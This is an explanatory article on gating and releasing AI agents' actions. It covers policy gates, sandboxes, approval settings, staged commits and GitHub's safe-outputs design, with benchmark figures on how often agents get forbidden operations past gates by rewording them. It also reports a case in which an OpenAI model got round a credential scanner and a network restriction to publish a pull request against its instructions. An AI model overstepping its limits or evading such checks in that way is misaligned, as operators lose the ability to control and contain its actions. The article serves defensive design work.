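Two of these checks can give different results for the same action even when both work as designed. A gate that checks command text makes mistakes when the wording is a poor guide to the effect. For example, a rule that recognises one command may miss another that does the same thing. A sandbox that checks file writes doesn't depend on wording, but it makes mistakes when a file's location is a poor guide to whether the write is harmful. It may let the package agent delete every source file in its own working copy, but block a test from storing a harmless temporary file somewhere else.

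An action takes effect only if the gate allows it and the sandbox allows its effects. Among the actions that the gate allows, the sandbox adds security by stopping dangerous ones and causes false denials by stopping legitimate ones. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, counted both kinds of stopped action.

### Jing's benchmark

Jing's system has four roles. A planner drafts actions, a policy gate evaluates them, a privileged executor rechecks each approval before running the action, and an auditor periodically reviews the log. The implementation is small, with 1,635 lines of Python and 17 policy rules, and the gate contains no language model. The gate accepts both ordinary command text and structured requests. A structured request names an operation from a closed vocabulary and gives full file paths, so the gate doesn't have to interpret a command language. Jing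 assumes that the agent is the attacker or is controlled by one, but cannot change the gate, the rules or the log.

The benchmark has 313 cases: 54 normal tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 attempts to get a forbidden operation past the gate by expressing it differently, 31 attacks on approvals, and 32 deliberate faults such as a missing policy file. Jing ran them against eight versions of the system. The main measure, effective attack success, is the share of bypass attempts that a version permits, excluding five that could not have run.

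| Version | Bypass attempts permitted (of 117) | Normal tasks wrongly refused (of 54) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution, no checks | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that reads command text | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full architecture | 30.8% | 0% |
| Full architecture with sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

A version that accepted only structured requests permitted 22.2% of bypass attempts, but only 18 of the attempts applied to it, so this figure isn't comparable with the others. Another version added a check for files altered after approval, but its bypass rate remained 30.8%.

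The sandbox's effect is the easiest to isolate because Jing compared two versions that differed only in whether they had it. It stopped 27 of the 36 bypass attempts that still got through without it. The fall from 43.6% to 30.8% came from several changes at once, and these results don't show which of them mattered.

All these figures count "ask" as permission, as if the agent approved its own request. This is realistic for a system that runs unattended, but it understates the protection when an attentive person reviews the requests. The figures also cover only the bypass attempts, so 7.7% is not the share of all dangerous actions that got through. Jing reports a separate false-allow rate of 23.0% for the sandboxed version, apparently 17 of the 74 openly dangerous operations.

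The policy gate wrongly refused none of the 54 normal tasks. With the sandbox added, the system refused 11. Jing reviewed these and found that five were read-only operations that the test had mistakenly treated as writes. That left six, or 11.1% (95% confidence interval 5.2% to 22.2%).

Jing traces the six refusals to a mismatch between the locations the gate and the sandbox allow. The gate's list includes the workspace and the computer's temporary area, while the sandbox permits writes only in the session's working directory. The gate can therefore allow a task that then fails when it tries to write. Jing recommends aligning the two boundaries, which would remove such refusals. But if the sandbox's area is expanded to match the gate's list, whatever the gate misses can reach the added folders too.

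### How well the sandbox result holds up

The 7.7% comes from a model of how the sandbox behaves, because Jing did not run every case in the real sandbox. As a check, Jing sent 94 of the bypass payloads to the real sandbox, on a relocated copy of the system. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, the sandbox layer refused 61 and five took effect, a rate of 7.6%.

The closeness of 7.6% to 7.7% is mostly luck. The model had predicted a rate of 3.0% for those 66 payloads. Across all 94, it predicted that five would take effect, and five did, but none were the ones it had predicted. Of the five that took effect, three deleted files inside the workspace, where the sandbox allows deletion. The agent's own scratch files contaminated the fourth result. The fifth escaped the sandbox, which confined deletions less fully than writes. Jing's model had assumed that blocking one meant blocking the other.

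A paired test gives better evidence that the sandbox stops many payloads from executing. Jing ran the same payloads with the sandbox on and off, and obtained 88 valid pairs. In 45 of them (51.1%), the system refused the payload with the sandbox on and executed it with the sandbox off. No pair showed the reverse.

The whole study is also limited by being a preprint from one independent researcher, Jing, who wrote both the system and the benchmark and ran everything on a single Windows machine. Jing froze the benchmark before testing any version but repaired the system after the benchmark exposed four defects, so the final version was not tested on entirely unseen cases.

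One of those defects made the system look safer than it was. An undefined variable caused two kinds of structured request to fail every time, and the system recorded each failure as a denial. Another defect caused the log the auditor depends on to lose 31.32% of its records when eight programs wrote to it at once. Jing fixed this by adding a lock that let only one program write at a time.

### The same cases with only a prompt

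For comparison, Jing instructed three models to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, with no gate to enforce it. Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra each judged 150 of the cases five times. By majority answer, they permitted 89.8%, 94.9% and 100% of the bypass cases, respectively. Claude Opus 5 failed to permit one normal task in 30, and the other two models permitted all of them.

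These percentages overstate the models' failure if a person is there to answer requests for approval. The prompt told the models to seek approval, so a model that asked about a dangerous command was following instructions, but Jing counted the request as permission. GPT-6 Astra never refused outright, but it asked for confirmation in 32.7% of its calls.

The samples also differ, because the models judged 59 bypass cases and 30 normal tasks, while the full system was tested on 117 and 54. Jing claims only that the comparison shows a direction. The models' inconsistency is a better reason not to rely on them. Even at temperature 0, which removes most randomness from a model's output, the five answers to a case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time.

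*AgentPolicyForge* (2026) reports a better result for prompts. Agents with no policy carried out forbidden calls in over 98% of the episodes built to provoke them. Putting the policy in the prompt reduced violations sharply, though many remained. A model trained as a guard outside the agent let about 8% of attacks through and refused about 9% of benign requests. Both rates are close to Jing's, but the tests have little in common.

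### Counting finished tasks

*AgentPolicyForge* also cautions that an agent whose harmless call passes the guard may still fail to complete its task. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured completed tasks. Sapien is a gate in the harness, developed mainly at Google. Before the agent starts, a model reads only the user's request and the tool descriptions, then writes a policy specifying which sequences of calls are permitted. If the user asks to "refund the person who sent me money last week", the agent must first list the transactions, and may then pay only a sender and amount from that list.

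The researchers compared Sapien with no policy and with a list of tool names written for each task. They used the 97 short tasks of AgentDojo and the 108 longer ones of Toolathlon, a benchmark with more than 600 tools. To test security, they assumed an attacker completely controlled the agent and checked whether the policy permitted any sequence of tool calls that would achieve the attacker's goal.

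On AgentDojo, Sapien's policies ruled out 93.2% to 95.2% of 949 attacks, depending on the model, while the lists of names ruled out 82.7% to 86.8%. The gap was wider on Toolathlon, where the attacks misused tools that the task needed. Sapien's policies ruled out 64.6% of the 212 attacks there, and the lists ruled out 32.4%.

Sapien reduced usefulness only slightly. With it, agents completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than without a policy, and their success rate on Toolathlon stayed within 4% of the unrestricted agent's. The coarser lists did worse than Sapien on Toolathlon because, as the comparison with Progent showed, a rule that specifies only a tool's name must allow every use of that tool or none. In one AgentDojo task, the list excluded email as too risky, so the agent could not send a reply that the user's to-do list called for.

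Tasks often failed under Sapien because the model that wrote the policy had not seen the data. One policy required "London Luxury Hotel" when the database entry was "London Luxury". A denial did less damage when the agent had another way to proceed. On Toolathlon, agents resolved 84% of blocked actions within one retry. On AgentDojo, most denials blocked the one change that the task required, and an allowed call followed only 17 of the 54 denials.

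Sapien also shows the agent its policy and explains each refusal. The operating-system limits in *Permission Denied* took effect without the agents' knowledge, which may partly explain why the blocked agents kept trying until they ran out of time. Sapien's approach takes longer, averaging 679 seconds per Toolathlon task compared with 548 without a policy.

Tiffany and colleagues tested their own system and wrote the Toolathlon attacks themselves. They also removed the general Python tool from every agent and had Sapien restrict which terminal commands could run, so the results are a poor guide to an agent that must run code it has just written. Most of the attacks that remained possible, 82.1% on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon, depended on the meaning of content, such as the text of a file the agent was allowed to write.

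### Codex: a sandbox with an approval policy

OpenAI's coding agent Codex combines two of these checks, a sandbox and an approval policy. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, users set the two separately, and the approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask.

| Sandbox and approval setting | Without asking | Beyond that |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only, ask on request | Read files | Ask before edits, commands or network access |
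| Workspace, ask on request | Read, edit and run commands in the workspace | Ask before outside edits or network access |
| Workspace, never ask | The same | No request, and the sandbox still applies |
| Full access, never ask | Anything | No sandbox and no approval |

Codex recommends the second setting for folders under version control and the first for other folders. Its workspace includes temporary directories, so this default avoids the mismatch that Jing found. Some folders inside the workspace stay read-only, including those that hold version-control records and Codex's own configuration, so a command in the sandbox cannot loosen the settings kept there.

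Codex turns network access off by default. If a user turns it on without also enabling a separate proxy, commands get unrestricted outbound access. With the proxy, Codex applies a list of allowed destinations, and a prohibition overrides a permission. OpenAI warns that its check on where a domain name leads is only a best effort, and advises anyone who expects attacks that exploit this to add controls at a lower layer. In the cloud version, Codex makes secrets available only while it prepares the environment, and removes them before the agent starts.

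An organisation can take some of these choices away from its staff. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, once administrators list the permission profiles that users may select, Codex denies every other profile, including any that a future version adds. This applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults to the settings themselves. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's own configuration, which permits the read-only and workspace sandboxes but not full access. It allows known destinations, blocks some others, and requires approval from a person or a reviewing agent for unfamiliar ones.

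OpenAI's configuration also has rules that let common, harmless commands run outside the sandbox without approval, such as viewing proposed changes on the code-hosting site GitHub. Codex recognises these commands by their opening words. An entry that is too broad has much worse consequences here than it would for a sandboxed command, because the sandbox can't block harmful actions that the text rule lets through.

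## Execution and release as two separate steps

A sandbox can confine the package agent's mistakes to one machine, but the agent's work is useful only if the good results eventually leave that machine. To separate execution from release, an operator first has to decide which effects count as release. If the definition is too narrow, results get out unchecked, and if it is too broad, the agent has to wait for approval of actions that affect nobody else.

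### Two tests for release

An effect is clearly a release if it reaches someone outside the closed environment and the operator, meaning whoever runs the agent, cannot undo it without that person's help. For example, a maintainer may be able to withdraw version 2.4 of the package from the registry, but can't remove it from computers where it is already installed.

| Effect | Reaches someone outside? | Can the operator undo it alone? |
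|---|---|---|
| Edit a file in the working copy | No | Yes |
| Delete the only copy of a file | No | No |
| Book a refundable hotel room | Yes | Usually, perhaps for a fee |
| Publish a new version | Yes | No |

Neither test depends on how dangerous the action is. Running a stranger's test script on a disposable copy of the project is risky because the script may destroy the copy, but this affects no outsider, and the operator can make another copy. Correcting a spelling mistake on the package's public website is a release, even though it carries almost no risk.

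Irreversible effects aren't always releases either, as the deleted file shows. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. Among the reports of incidents or demonstrated attacks that made clear whether the user could recover, 40% were unrecoverable, with total data loss in 23% and partial loss in 17%. Public reports probably overstate the share, since people are more likely to write about a disaster than about a file they quickly restored. But a gate that checks only what leaves the machine won't stop an agent from deleting a file on it, so the file needs a backup or the agent needs to work on a copy.

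The hotel booking reaches an outsider, but the operator can normally cancel it. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) treats bookings as reversible at a cost and lets the agent make them immediately, while holding back the confirmation email. Whether the booking can be reversed depends on the hotel's terms, and the hotel sees it before any cancellation. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between tasks, explains that agents often can't literally undo outside effects because they don't own them. Only 27 of the 435 works it reviewed offered any way to roll back.

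### Holding output until the state behind it is safe

Engineers faced a similar problem long before agents, in systems that recover from crashes. Such a system saves its state from time to time and restarts from a saved state after a failure. If one process sends a message and then restarts from a state saved before it did so, the receiver has a message that the sender has no record of sending, so the receiver has to return to an earlier state too. One restart can force another until the whole computation is back at its beginning.

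A system can at least roll back its own internal state. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) uses "outside world" for everything that cannot roll back. A printer cannot take back a character, and a cash machine cannot recover the money it has handed to a customer. Before the system sends any output there, it must ensure it can recover the state that produced the output, whatever fails later. Engineers call this the output commit problem. Inputs need similar care because the outside world may not be able to repeat them, so a common approach is to save each input before a program processes it. The survey measures how long these precautions delay outgoing messages and how much they slow the system as a whole.

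Some file systems make a program wait until its data is on the disk, which is slow. If the program doesn't wait, a user may read "saved" on the screen just before a power failure destroys the data. *Rethink the Sync* (Nightingale, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2006) describes a faster way to prevent this, called external synchrony. The program continues immediately, but the operating system holds its output to the screen or network in a buffer until the changes that output depends on are on the disk. The same restriction applies to any second program that reads from the first. If the operating system can't track a dependency, it makes the program wait. On tests with heavy disk use, the system ran within 7% of the speed of a file system that doesn't wait for the disk.

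This works because only people and other machines count as observers. A program can continue before its data is written to disk, as long as no outside observer sees the result before then. An agent in a closed environment can likewise keep working while its actions await approval.

However, a computer can check that data has reached the disk, while no comparable check exists for whether the package agent's new version is fit to publish. An approver has to judge that, which takes longer, and the approver can make mistakes.

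### Work on a copy, then decide

In the corresponding pattern for agents, the agent works on a copy, the system records the effects, and an approver decides whether the system keeps or discards the result. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) describes this in database terms. An agent's task "commits" only if it meets the required conditions. Otherwise, the system rolls back its effects or compensates for them with new actions, such as refunding a payment.

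*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early system of this kind. It argued that people can judge the outcome of an action more easily than the code that would produce it, so the system runs the action first and asks the user to accept it afterwards. For a database, it can hold a change open until the user accepts it, which makes the undo reliable but may keep other users waiting. Or it can apply the change immediately and have the model write a command to reverse it, which is first tested on a small mock database that the model also writes. For files, it can use version control to undo changes.

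Effects on outside services were harder to undo. GoEX could delete a message it had posted on Slack, but it couldn't unsend an email. For actions that couldn't be undone, Patil and colleagues limited permissions instead, for example by letting an assistant read mail but not send it. They also conceded that checking afterwards doesn't suit every task. One can judge a cake by tasting it, but judging an audit report may require checking how it was produced.

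More recent systems hold outside effects back until after the decision. In the design that Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe in *Cordon*, changes to files go to a shadow copy, which the agent can read and edit as if it were the real folder. Messages and other outgoing actions go to an outbox. At the end of the task, Cordon evaluates everything together, then either applies the file changes and sends what is in the outbox, or discards both. Its condition for a task T is

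commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, Cₜ) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D).

Cₜ stands for the user's intent, the agent's authority and the policy in force at decision time t. E is the set of outgoing effects, and W and D are the local writes and deletions. Cordon may commit only if the task satisfies the current rules, no effects have gone out yet, and it can still restore the files.

Evaluating the whole task can expose problems that no single step shows. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that happen to contain an access key, summarises them, and drafts a Slack message to the engineers on duty. Every step is routine, but the summary may carry the key into the message. Cordon records which results came from which, so the connection between the log and the message is available for the release decision.

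Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows. Without protection, the harmful effect occurred in all 45. Imitations of existing defences prevented 14 in time, and Cordon prevented all 45. The researchers built the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon's rules address, so the perfect score mostly confirms that Cordon works as designed. The result also covers only effects that Cordon can observe. If a plugin doesn't declare what it does, Cordon has to refuse the call or record that an effect may have escaped.

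### Judging a command by what it did

Cordon decides mainly by fixed rules. Caper, the system described in *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), instead gives the recorded effects to a language model. This addresses the problem with the package agent's "run the tests" request, which looks the same whether or not the test code is harmful. In the paper's example, a standard command to clean and rebuild a project removes only temporary files when run in one folder but deletes the source code and its history when run in another, because a file in the project determines what "clean" means.

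For each command the agent proposes, Caper does the following:

1. It takes a snapshot of the container, a sandboxed environment with the network switched off.
2. It runs the command in the container and records what the command does, without yet showing the agent the output.
3. It condenses the record into a short report of lasting file changes, attempted connections, output, and reads of credentials and other protected files. The median report is 0.9 KB, compared with 62.5 KB for the raw record.
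4. A second model reads the report along with the user's task and the conversation, and answers allow or block.
5. If the answer is allow, the container keeps its new state and the agent receives the output. If it is block, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

An allowed command runs only once, so the local effects that the approver judged are the ones that remain.

Wu and colleagues ran Caper on 682 tasks from SABER, a benchmark of ordinary development requests that cause harm if the agent carries them out carelessly. Harm occurred in 6.7% of the tasks, compared with 19.7% when the same agent ran without approval. The agent also completed fewer tasks safely (48.6%, down from 57.4%) and more often declined or stopped to ask the user (19.1%, up from 9.1%).

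A second benchmark, built from Zhong and colleagues' tests, has 102 tasks in which a tool does its job but also deletes or overwrites a file it shouldn't touch. Each task has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Caper reduced the harm rate from 71.6% to 7.8% and wrongly blocked the command in 1.0% of the safe versions. The best of six existing systems had a harm rate of 35.3%.

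Running the command first seems to help mostly by reducing false denials. Without the report of effects, the same approver let harm through in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. Wu and colleagues also tried having a model predict the effects from the code. Harm fell to 3.9%, lower than with observed effects, but the approver still blocked 61.8% of the safe twins because it couldn't confirm that the tools were safe.

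The benchmark may make the approver's job look easier than it is. When the approver saw only the command and its observed effects, without the user's request, harm fell to 1.0% and there were no false denials. An unexpected deletion of source code looks wrong whatever the task is. In real work, the user may have asked for the same deletion, and the approver would need to see the request to know that.

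The 35.3% figure is for YoloFS, Zhong and colleagues' system, which stages all file changes until the user accepts them. It shows the agent a summary after each command and leaves the agent to undo mistakes. Of the 36 dangerous runs in which the agent undid nothing, 33 ended in harm. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that someone other than the agent should judge the effects. But they scored the staged files before any user had reviewed them, and that review is part of YoloFS's protection. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, agents noticed and undid hidden damage in 8 of 11 tasks, and the changes in the other three remained in staging, where a user could still reject them.

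Caper's tests included no attacker who knew how it works, and each system ran each task only once. Caper's approval of a change also does not release it. The change stays in the container, and with the network off, something else still has to carry the result outside.

### A publication that closing did not undo

OpenAI's July 2026 account of the long-running model that got round a credential scanner also describes a release against instructions. The model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a method that improved the result considerably. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions tell participants to submit results as a pull request, a proposed change on GitHub that anyone can read. The model followed the contest's instructions and got past a network restriction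 to open a pull request.

OpenAI closed the request quickly, but other participants had already seen it and used the method. Six successive record submissions cite it. One came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was testing on the same contest. OpenAI could close the request without anyone else's help, but it couldn't make the other participants forget the method, so the publication counted as a release under both tests.

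The method was a schedule for lowering the learning rate, a setting that controls how much each training step changes a model. It posed little danger, and an approver looking only for malicious code might well have let it through. The problem was the destination, because the contest's instructions contradicted the one OpenAI had specified. A separate release step can take that choice away from the agent, because the operator fixes the destination and the agent supplies only the result. But this works only while the agent's environment stays closed. Although OpenAI's earlier models had given up on the pull request when they met the restriction, the same boundary was not strong enough to stop a more persistent model.

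### Cases near the line

Fetching a web page sends a request to an outside server. If the agent puts a customer's name in the address, whoever runs the server can record it, and the operator can't erase that record. Such a request is a release by both tests, even if the agent throws the page away. Caper treats attempted connections as releases too. With the network off, its report lists the destination, the program that tried to connect and the files that program had read beforehand, all before any data leaves.

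Wu and colleagues suggest that an operator could still allow access to package registries, because the registry's reply stays in the container and disappears if Caper restores the snapshot. Restoring the snapshot deletes the reply, but the request has already gone out and may have carried private data. It is safer to let the agent read stored copies of outside material, or to fix the list of permitted addresses before the agent has seen anything private.

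Whether a message to colleagues who work for the operator counts as a release depends on where the closed environment ends. If it ends at the agent's machine, the message is a release to a small audience. GoEX treats deletion as an undo for Slack messages, but that works only if nobody has read the message. Cordon puts such messages in the outbox with everything else. The operator may reasonably require less approval for a message to the engineers on duty than for a public post, although any colleague can forward the message to more people.

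When one agent hands its work to another, the second agent should inherit the restrictions on that work, as external synchrony suggests. If the package agent passes unapproved notes to an agent that writes the project's newsletter, the newsletter has to wait until someone approves the notes. Cordon's record of which results came from which could support this rule, because it tracks information through summaries and rewording. The handover itself is a release if the second agent belongs to another company, or if it can publish on its own and nobody tracks what it received. In either case, the operator can no longer hold back anything produced from the work.

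An operator may be able to withdraw an internal deployment without being able to undo its effects. Suppose an agent's new code goes live on a service that only employees use. The operator can restore the old version without outside help, but that won't reverse any wrong invoices the new version sent or recover records it deleted. OpenAI's model is a related example, although people deployed it. OpenAI paused internal access after the incidents and later restored it in limited form, also without outside help, but the pull request remained public knowledge throughout. It is therefore sensible to treat an internal deployment as a release if the deployed system can affect people or data outside the environment in which it was tested.

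### What holding results back costs

Caper's approver took a median of 3.2 seconds per decision, and the snapshots and recording added about half a second for an allowed command and 1.5 seconds for a blocked one. A SABER task involves about ten decisions, so checking every command takes roughly 40 seconds per task. The cost of model calls rose from about 0.6 to 1.9 cents per task.

In Cordon's results, task time depended on the approver's decisions. When an approver accepted everything, the average task took 31.35 seconds instead of 25.55. When it rejected risky tasks, the average fell to 23.64 seconds because those tasks ended early. These waits lasted only seconds, but a sleeping maintainer could delay a release for eight hours. Cordon also copies the working files before each command, which slows it down on large projects.

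Nightingale and colleagues' file system avoids some of this delay by saving data right away only when output is waiting for it. Similarly, the package agent could edit and test all afternoon and ask for one decision when it wants to propose its change. In Zhong and colleagues' tests on 112 routine tasks, the agent interrupted the user less often with staging, and its success rate stayed at 99%. But the approver has more to review at once, and a rejection can waste a whole afternoon's work, far more than if each step were reviewed separately.

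The real project may also change while the agent works on its copy. A maintainer might replace the parser while the package agent is fixing the old one, so the agent's tests would pass on code that is no longer in the project. Before applying file changes, Cordon checks that the staged files still match its record of them. Atomix goes further and cancels a task if something the agent read has since changed. The agent can then retry with current information. Both checks prevent some bad releases but lead to repeated work, and a busy project may force many retries.

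Outgoing effects can also fail separately. If the outbox holds a new package version and an announcement, the registry may accept the version before the mail server rejects the announcement. Mohammadi and colleagues' design reports such partial releases to the operator, because no program above the individual services can make them all succeed or fail together.

Tasks are hardest when the agent needs an outside answer before it can continue. When Atomix holds back an email, it returns only a notice that the email is queued. That is enough if sending the email was the last step. But an agent arranging a meeting needs the recipient's reply, and an agent booking a trip needs the confirmation numbers, so Atomix makes reservations immediately. In its tests, Atomix released all 500 valid emails and none of the 500 invalid ones, but that result requires someone to have classified each action correctly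 beforehand.

Simulated answers can fill some of the gaps. Wu and colleagues suggest routing requests to a program that records them and replies with placeholders, though an agent may base its next steps on a made-up reply. Patil and colleagues hoped that services would offer dry runs, in which the service checks a request and previews the result without carrying it out. A registry could use one to tell the package agent whether it would accept version 2.4. But a dry run can't show how a person will respond. An agent answering customers in a live chat releases something with every message, so its operator has to approve each reply, accept a delay, or set rules in advance for what it may send.

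## How a release gate works in software projects

A project that wants the package agent to propose fixes, but not decide where they go, can run it in GitHub Agentic Workflows, GitHub's system for agents that work on the projects it hosts. A workflow is a file of instructions that GitHub carries out when something happens in a project, such as a new bug report. It consists of jobs, each with its own permissions. According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), the security design assumes that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't, communicate through unintended channels and misuse the channels it has. One of its principles is therefore to stage and vet all writes.

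GitHub calls its release gate "safe outputs". Maintainers list the kinds of operation that the agent may request, such as posting a comment or opening a pull request. The agent can only submit requests, and a separate job with write permission decides whether to carry them out. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft dated 1 October, presents this as an alternative to denying agents write access, giving them broad permissions, or having a person approve every operation, which GitHub considers a bottleneck. The first gate is therefore a program, and people normally review the agent's work afterwards, when they read the pull request.

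### From a declaration to a pull request

Suppose a bug report reveals that the parser crashes on an empty file. The report starts the workflow, and the package agent fixes the code in its working copy and runs the tests. It then calls a tool named "create_pull_request", which can't create anything by itself. The tool belongs to a gateway, a small server beside the agent that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. The gateway compares the call with a schema, a formal description of the fields that a request must and may contain. A pull request must have a title and a body, and may name a branch, labels and a few other things. If the call fits, the gateway adds one line to a file:

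```
{"type": "create_pull_request", "title": "Fix crash on empty input", "body": "The parser failed on an empty file. This adds a check and a test.", "branch": "fix-empty-input"}
```

When the agent has finished, its job uploads the file to GitHub's storage, and the second job downloads it from there. GitHub rules out shared folders, network connections and environment variables for this transfer, because its storage keeps a log and makes tampering evident. The schema check was the first of seven stages. The second job handles the rest in a fixed order:

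1. It counts the requests of each type and compares the count with the limit.
2. It cleans the text.
3. It removes links to websites that are not on the maintainers' list, if they have set one.
4. It checks the target repository.
5. It replaces temporary references, such as a reference to an issue that doesn't exist yet, with real ones.
6. It performs the operation.

If any check fails, the job must not perform that operation. Here every check passes, so the job opens the pull request. By default it opens a draft, with a footer that links to the run that produced it.

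Three other declarations would fail:

- `{"type": "create_pull_request", "title": "Fix crash on empty input"}` has no body. The gateway refuses it immediately and gives the reason, so the agent can add a body and try again.
- Two complete requests for pull requests exceed the default limit of one per run. The second job refuses both, because carrying out only part of a batch could leave the project in an inconsistent state. By then the agent has stopped, so it can't withdraw one of them to save the other.
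- `{"type": "merge_pull_request", "pull_request_number": 88, "repo": "other-project/parser"}` asks to merge a change in somebody else's repository. Even if the maintainers have enabled merging, the job refuses, because every other repository is off limits unless an allowlist names it.

The merging tool also never merges into a project's default branch, the main line of the code, and maintainers can't switch this restriction off. The package agent therefore can't use the tool to put its own fix on that branch.

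### Credentials, permissions and targets

The agent's job receives a token, a digital key that lets it read the project but not change it. An attacker who takes over the agent through a planted instruction gets only that key. The keys for writing stay with the second job, and GitHub also forbids putting them in prompts, logs, error messages or the file of requests.

The draft isn't quite consistent about where this boundary lies. Its diagram gives the gateway no access to GitHub's API and places every write in the second job. But a threat added on 23 September involves a gateway server that holds the GitHub token and later pushes code from a folder the agent can write to. Misleading settings planted in that folder could make the server misidentify the repository it is handling. The countermeasures include consulting a list of repositories prepared before the run and checking the allowlist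 before any push. GitHub accepts that an attacker could still influence which folder the pushed code comes from.

Each job should also have only the permissions that its operations need. For example, a job that opens issues can write to issues but not to pull requests. A job that opens pull requests has to create a branch, so it can also write to the repository's contents. By default it can write to issues too, because it opens an issue if the pull request fails. Turning off this fallback removes the need for the issues permission. Unneeded permissions can remain for a long time because nobody questions them. Until July 2026, jobs that only posted comments or added labels had permission to read the repository's contents. GitHub then removed that permission because it served no purpose.

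The agent can't choose a target unless the maintainers let it. By default, the job posts the agent's comment on the report that started the run and ignores any other number the agent supplies. A stranger therefore can't write a bug report that makes the agent use this tool to post in another discussion. But because the job doesn't reject a request with the wrong number, a comment meant for another discussion still appears on the original report, where it may make no sense.

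GitHub was still tightening these rules in the months before the October draft. On 7 August it removed a field that let an agent pick an existing comment to edit. A second revision with the same date restored it, but only for comments on a list that the agent doesn't control. On 12 September GitHub extended the default target rule to updating issues and adding and removing labels.

Errors generally lead to refusal, in keeping with Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults. GitHub has a newer way of closing issues that allows for review and an older one that doesn't. The October revision stops the job from falling back on the older one when the newer one fails, unless GitHub's server replies that the newer one isn't available.

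A refusal normally affects only one request or one type of request. If a line in the file is damaged, the job skips it with a warning and processes the others. GitHub is also more lenient when someone can still review the result. A threat detector can scan the agent's output, and in its "warn" mode a suspicious pull request still goes out with a prominent caution attached. If the detector breaks down, the pull request goes out with a different warning. The job refuses a request to merge or to change labels if the detector reports a threat in it, because such a request leaves no draft for anyone to review.

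### Preview mode and what still gets through

Maintainers can try a workflow in preview mode before they let it write anything. In this mode, the second job produces a summary with the number of operations and the full text of each, without performing them. Maintainers can preview all operations or only some types, such as pull requests but not labels.

GitHub calls this "staged mode". Unlike the systems in the previous section, it doesn't hold a result until someone releases it. Once the maintainers turn preview off, the agent runs again and may write something different. A good preview is therefore evidence of how the workflow tends to behave, but it doesn't count as approval of any particular pull request.

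GitHub admits that an agent misled by planted text may still produce "legitimate-seeming but contextually inappropriate content within configured limits". Suppose the pull request that fixes the crash also removes a check on the size of the input. It is still within those limits, because it has a title and a body, is the only one in the run, and goes to the right repository. The cleaning stage doesn't help, because it works on titles and descriptions, removing unsafe links and hidden comments and disarming text that would trigger a command or notify people who aren't on a list. Some checks do apply to the changed code, such as special treatment for a set of protected files, but they depend on which files the agent touched. GitHub recommends monitoring and periodic review for the remaining risk.

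The limits also apply to each run separately, and runs don't coordinate. If every bug report starts a run and each run can open one pull request, fifty reports can leave maintainers with fifty pull requests to read, even though the first gate worked as designed.

It's hard to judge from the specification alone how well all this works, because GitHub rates most of the safeguards as high or medium in effectiveness but gives no attack success rates or counts of false denials. The figures from Jing and from Wu and colleagues at least come from running test cases. The specification does list tests for implementers to perform, including attempts to exceed limits and reach other repositories.

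### Starting the tests

When a pull request arrives, many projects automatically run their tests on it, a practice called continuous integration (CI). GitHub's service for this is GitHub Actions. The package agent has already run the same tests in its sandbox, but the project's test run may have access to tokens, secrets or permissions that the sandbox lacked. The code in the pull request runs with that access, so starting the tests can have effects outside the sandbox before any maintainer has accepted the change.

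A reviewer could read the code before starting the tests, but would then have to judge it without the test results. The agent would also have to wait for the reviewer before it could find out whether its fix works on the project's machines.

According to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, GitHub treats Copilot coding agent, its own agent for writing code, like an outside contributor to an open-source project. By default, no workflow runs on Copilot's changes until a person presses a button to approve it. In March 2026, GitHub added a setting that lets a repository's administrators skip this approval, for projects that want faster feedback despite the risk. Pull requests from Agentic Workflows don't start CI by default either, according to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*.

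In August 2026 GitHub added an experimental option between these two. An agent can ask for a waiting test run to start, and the job with write permission decides by rule. GitHub requires that job to approve the run only if all of these hold:

- The maintainers have listed the file name of the test workflow.
- The run belongs only to the pull request that started the agent's workflow, or to others that the maintainers have listed.
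- The code comes from the project's own repository or another allowed one.
- The pull request changes no protected files.

The job also needs a key that the maintainers supply separately, because the default key isn't allowed to approve runs. These rules check where the code came from and which files it changes, but not what it does. A harmful test in an unprotected file would pass these checks if it came from an allowed repository. A person who approves a run without reading the code provides no more protection than the rules, and possibly less, since the job checks the protected files every time.

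The decision to run a proposal's tests matters less if the test run can't access anything valuable. Maintainers can give the run few permissions and keep the publishing key elsewhere, such as in a GitHub deployment environment, which can withhold secrets from a job until somebody approves it. The tests can then run automatically on every proposal, while using the publishing key still requires approval later.

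### Two gates closer to the users

After a maintainer has accepted the fix, the project still has to build version 2.4 and publish it. Two more gates can apply to these steps, whether or not an agent did the work.

| Gate | What waits | Who decides | What it can add to the first gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe outputs | A declared operation | A program | |
| Deployment environment | A job and the secrets it needs | Usually one of the listed reviewers | A check on the source branch, and a decision to deploy now |
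| Staged publication | A finished package version | A maintainer who proves their identity | Inspection of the exact files that users would install |

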